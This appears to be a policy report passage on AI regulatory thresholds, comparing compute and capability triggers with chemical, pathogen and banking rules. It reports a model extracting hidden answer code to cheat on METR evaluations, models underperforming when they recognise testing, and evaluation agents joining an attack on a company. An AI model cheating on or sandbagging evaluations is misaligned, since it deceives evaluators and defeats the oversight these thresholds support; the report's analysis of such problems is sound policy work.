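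Three interviews with former officials are a thin basis for these conclusions. The study acknowledges that its evaluations are the researchers' own judgements and that some of its AI lessons do not rest on evidence from the program. One such lesson is licensing, which AI experts already had reasons to favour. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, later acknowledged that researchers had largely chosen such case studies by intuition. They scored federal agencies on measures such as staff expertise, fines against large companies and how often their rules mention risk assessment. The EPA ranked first and the Federal Reserve second. Counting words and fines can't show whether an agency's rules work, but the result is a reason to test lessons from chemical and financial regulation too.

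### Lists fall behind new hazards

Lists work less well for emerging or poorly understood risks, according to *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, a set of recommendations to Congress from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. For example, regulators added the virus that causes SARS to the select agent list nine years after the outbreak.

The main AI laws do not rely on a list of dangerous models, so they seem to avoid this weakness. But companies' safety frameworks list dangers, and a danger can be missing from a list just as a pathogen can. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two models released in April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for cyberattacks,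 so OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no such threshold, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered nothing under its policy.

Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily. And with only ten attempts per model, chance would produce a gap at least this large in Mythos Preview's favour about 8% of the time if the two models were equally capable. But both models met OpenAI's definition of High, and only OpenAI had committed to acting on that result.

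The lesson therefore applies to lists of dangers more than to lists of models. A company or legislature can reduce the problem by adding a general category for serious dangers it has not named, as Canada does for unlisted microbes. Someone then needs a functional test to judge what belongs in that category.

### A functional trigger needs a good test

Seveso's hazard classes work because chemists have standard tests with fixed cut-offs. In biology, by contrast, the National Research Council found that scientists could not predict from a genome how dangerous a new microbe would be. AI evaluators have an advantage over biologists because they can run a finished model many times and watch what it does, but they still lack agreed ways to score the results.

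METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would take to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was very different depending on how it treated the cheating attempts.

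| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a law imposed stricter duties at 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. None is obviously right. An attempt that exploits a flaw in the test doesn't show that the model can do the task, but finding the flaw may take skills that a regulator should worry about.

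METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is consistent with this judgement, as it treats the model as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks but finds that it did not reach even the High level for self-improvement. METR may well be right, but a company contesting a legal designation could point out that the main measurement was inconclusive. The public also has to trust the arrangement, because OpenAI had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

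Biological misuse is harder to test because a model's advice is only part of what an attacker needs. In a hypothetical example, a plot has a 20% chance of getting through the planning stage and a 10% chance at each of two laboratory stages, so its overall chance of success is 0.2% (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a model raises the chance at the planning stage to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.8%. If the model also raises the chance at each laboratory stage to 30%, the overall chance rises to 7.2%. A test that covers only planning would give the same result in both of these cases. Anterola and colleagues found that most existing tests concentrate on information and planning, and they declined to propose a numerical threshold for biological risk because the evidence was too limited.

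Companies' own thresholds are often no clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds was quantitative, and that the company had not explained how it would measure that one. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, but acknowledged in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

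AI models may also underperform when they recognise that they are being tested, whereas a liquid's vapour ignites at the same temperature whether or not anyone is testing it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites research in which advanced models did this. For now, capability thresholds are more like predictions about pathogens than Seveso's hazard classes. They could become more like the hazard classes if evaluators agreed on tasks, scoring rules and how to handle cheating before they tested a model.

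### Adding up risks that are small on their own

The Seveso rules add up the stocks on a site because many small quantities can together be as dangerous as one large one. AI has a similar problem when a developer runs many copies of a model at once. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. A training compute threshold doesn't account for how many agents are running. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that none of the compute thresholds it reviews addresses inference, the computing used to run a model after training.

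An AI summation rule could count the agents that a developer runs at one time. A regulator might, for example, set one threshold at 1,000 agents that can browse the internet and another at 100 agents that can run programs on outside computers. A developer with 600 of the first and 50 of the second would score

600/1,000 + 50/100 = 1.1

and come under the rules, although neither group crosses its threshold alone.

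A threshold on the number of agents a developer runs would cover large groups of agents that current laws do not, but the number of agents is a less reliable measure of danger than the quantity of a chemical. Agents can exchange information and divide up a task, so a hundred of them may be far more than a hundred times as dangerous as one. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so a single malicious instruction could affect all of them. A developer could lower its count by giving each agent more work. A count based on inference compute would be harder to avoid this way, but an agent that writes poetry would count the same as one that probes networks for the same amount of compute.

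Mehta proposes a different sum, modelled on bank regulation. Each model's score is its training compute multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and rated 0.5 for autonomy and 0.4 for reach would score 4 × 10²⁵. A model trained with a quarter of that compute would get the same score if it were rated 0.8 for autonomy and 1 for reach. A government coordinator would then combine scores across companies and look for weaknesses the companies share, such as a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that works on several companies' models.

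Mehta's proposal addresses a gap, but nobody has tested it. It measures autonomy and reach relative to the highest levels in the industry, which Mehta considers an advantage because the scale keeps up with progress. But a relative scale would miss any rise in autonomy that all models shared, just as the Basel score misses growth that all banks share.

A threshold for damage from a single incident can miss small harms that add up across many victims. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues put the extra harm from cyber misuse at $67.9 billion a year if developers give the public access to the most advanced models. About 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, which individually fall far below California's threshold of $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The split depends on the researchers' own assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of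 using AI for defence. It shows how small harms could dominate the total, but doesn't establish that they do. To capture such harms, a legislature could require reports of yearly losses as well as of single disasters.

### Companies adjust to the threshold

Banks reduce their derivatives at the end of the year to lower their scores, and AI developers will have similar reasons to stay below a threshold. Training compute is harder to manipulate this way because it is a running total, and a developer can't undo operations it has already performed.

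Heim and Koessler add that a developer could lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. If they are right, a capability threshold will be easier for companies to game than a compute threshold, especially if they choose the tests themselves.

Compute thresholds are weaker on reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain rely on developers' figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. A developer might split training between organisations that report separately, or use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Without verified figures, regulators can't tell whether developers are already doing this.

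Bank regulation offers a partial remedy. Large banks may calculate their risk-weighted assets with their own models, but under Basel rules the result must be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives €1 trillion and a bank's model gives €600 billion, the bank must use €725 billion. Mehta suggests AI developers likewise publish their own risk score and one from a standard table, so that outsiders can see any gap. This would limit favourable assumptions only if the standard table were reasonably accurate, and nobody has built one for AI yet.

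He also favours thresholds that move with AI progress, because companies would find it harder to time their releases around them. But honest developers would also find it harder to know in advance which duties will apply. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the formula for moving the threshold and fixing its value before a training run begins.

### Courts and new governments can undo a trigger

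A federal court struck down MetLife's designation, and a new administration dropped the appeal. A similar political reversal has already happened in AI policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order used a simple quantity threshold, so a president can cancel a trigger created by a predecessor's executive order even when applying it requires no discretion.

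The EU's trigger is better protected from court challenges because the AI Act itself contains the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If a court annulled the designation of a model below that threshold, the presumption for models above it would remain. The United States had no comparable fallback for nonbank financial firms.

That protection is incomplete, because the European Commission can change the figure through a delegated act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this power as a way to keep up with fast innovation. A future Commission under pressure from industry could also use it to exempt models from the rules by raising the threshold. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so there is little basis yet for predicting how judges will treat a contested AI designation. MetLife's case still suggests that, as a precaution, regulators should record how a model could cause harm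 and explain any departure from earlier guidance.

### Reviews take years and model releases take months

The latest revision of the select agent list took 58 months. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology found that the government took 13 years to update its guidance on DNA synthesis and 10 years to modernise its rules on risky pathogen research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, over 13 years, the compute used to train leading AI models grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about 800-fold during a 58-month revision. Eleven weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6.

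Slow review is therefore an even bigger problem for AI than it was for pathogens. But regulators do not have to make every decision quickly. In an emergency, an AI regulator could tighten a threshold immediately, much as CDC listed the SARS chimeras in a day, and set an expiry date so that it has to reconsider the change. Mehta proposes something similar, in which normal safeguards are based on gradual trends but are tightened immediately after a failed test for dangerous abilities.

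A threshold can also update automatically, so that officials don't need to keep choosing a new number. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the usual rate of progress and triggering extra safeguards when a model breaks the trend. But steady progress can still lead to dangerous capabilities, and a model that stays on trend would never meet the trigger. Their method is therefore better for detecting sudden changes than for limiting what a model may do.

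### Where AI differs from tonnes, microbes and banks

A chemical company that sells ten tonnes of chlorine has ten tonnes less, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) still has the model and can't recall the copies other people download. Microbes are a closer comparison because they also multiply, which is why the select agent rules exempt small amounts of toxins but not of live pathogens.

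Running a copy still takes chips and electricity, so a regulator has something physical to measure. Risk also depends on how a developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues use public access through the developer's own service as their baseline. They rate restricted access as less risky and published weights as potentially more risky, because users can remove the safeguards from published weights. An AI trigger could therefore require stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes weights, since nobody can reverse that decision.

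A model's abilities can also grow after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can be equivalent to a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the lower figure, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁵, the EU threshold. Older regimes deal with some changes of this kind, such as heating a solvent or restoring a weakened strain's virulence, and the person who makes the change usually has the legal duty. With a published model, a stranger may make the change without telling the developer. Heim and Koessler recommend periodically retesting improved versions, which is practical while the developer controls access but much less so once the model is published.

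AI regulators also have few accidents to learn from, whereas chemical regulators had records such as the 167 reactive accidents that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined. Anterola and colleagues had to base their cyber calculation on a rough estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Any threshold they derive from it is subject to that uncertainty. Scarce evidence is not unique to AI, since Seveso's toxic tonnages also rest mostly on judgement. But AI evidence goes out of date faster, because a serious incident may involve a model that its developer has already replaced.

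Mehta, who draws heavily on bank regulation, also points out that a central bank can lend money to stop a financial panic, but no institution can do the equivalent after a dangerous model has spread. Preventive rules therefore matter more for AI. He accepts that scores and tiers borrowed from banking could give false assurance if the measurements behind them are poor.

### The case for layers, and what they cost

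A layered trigger could combine these lessons. A simple screen, such as training compute, selects models for closer attention. A functional test then determines which duties apply. Officials can also designate a model that the screen missed. Heim and Koessler support the first two layers and argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome duties. They point out that EPA's ecological risk assessments similarly start with a simple check of contaminant levels.

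The select agent program already works partly this way. Its list determines which laboratories must register, and officials then judge particular experiments. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that the program received 113 requests between 2014 and 2021 for experiments that might need special approval. Officials found that 20 met the definition of an experiment requiring approval, and they refused 8 of those. They could review each request individually because the list had already limited how many they received.

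Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous. A compute screen selects 50 models, including 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. A functional test costs $1 million per model and identifies three-quarters of the dangerous models it examines.

| Approach (invented figures) | Cost of tests | Dangerous models identified |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model | $1 billion | 15 of 20 |
| Screen, then test | $50 million | 12 of 20 |
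| Screen and test, then designate two of the models the screen missed | $50 million plus investigation | 14 of 20 |

The screen saves $950 million but leaves three additional dangerous models unidentified, or about $317 million saved for each one. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unidentified model would probably do. The example also shows why designation is useful. When a test follows a screen, either step can miss a dangerous model, and designation gives officials another way to bring that model under regulation.

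*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would give the first layer more power than Heim and Koessler would, making compute the main trigger for pausing development because tests can't find failures that evaluators have not thought of. It would use test results to adjust the compute threshold over time. The point about unknown failures is sound, but a pause is a severe consequence to base on such a crude proxy, and a compute threshold does not protect against an unexpected failure in a smaller model.

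The main objection to a layered trigger is that it costs more than a single threshold and gives officials more discretion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that obligations should match the risk and the regulated organisation's resources. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that computing would cost about $70 million for a 10²⁶ training run and about $7 million for a 10²⁵ run. A $1 million test would add about 1.4% to the cost of the larger run and 14% to that of the smaller. Mehta warns that such costs can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and suggests free compliance tools and lighter duties for small developers. A regulator could also begin with a short test and require the full one only if the result were worrying.

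Discretion is the harder part of the objection to answer. Mehta notes that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those that fall out of favour. His safeguards include strict limits on how officials use the reports, court review of designations and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. These would help, but each has a drawback. A company could use court review to delay, and opponents could try to end the system whenever the laws came up for renewal.

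However, AI regulation would still involve discretion even if officials had none. The American state laws leave the judgement about danger to developers, and Anterola and colleagues found that developers often rely on private tests that outsiders can't check. An official who has to publish reasons and defend them in court is easier to hold to account than a company that judges its own product. Legislators could limit the damage from delay by applying modest, reversible duties, such as tighter security and restricted access, while a company contests its designation.
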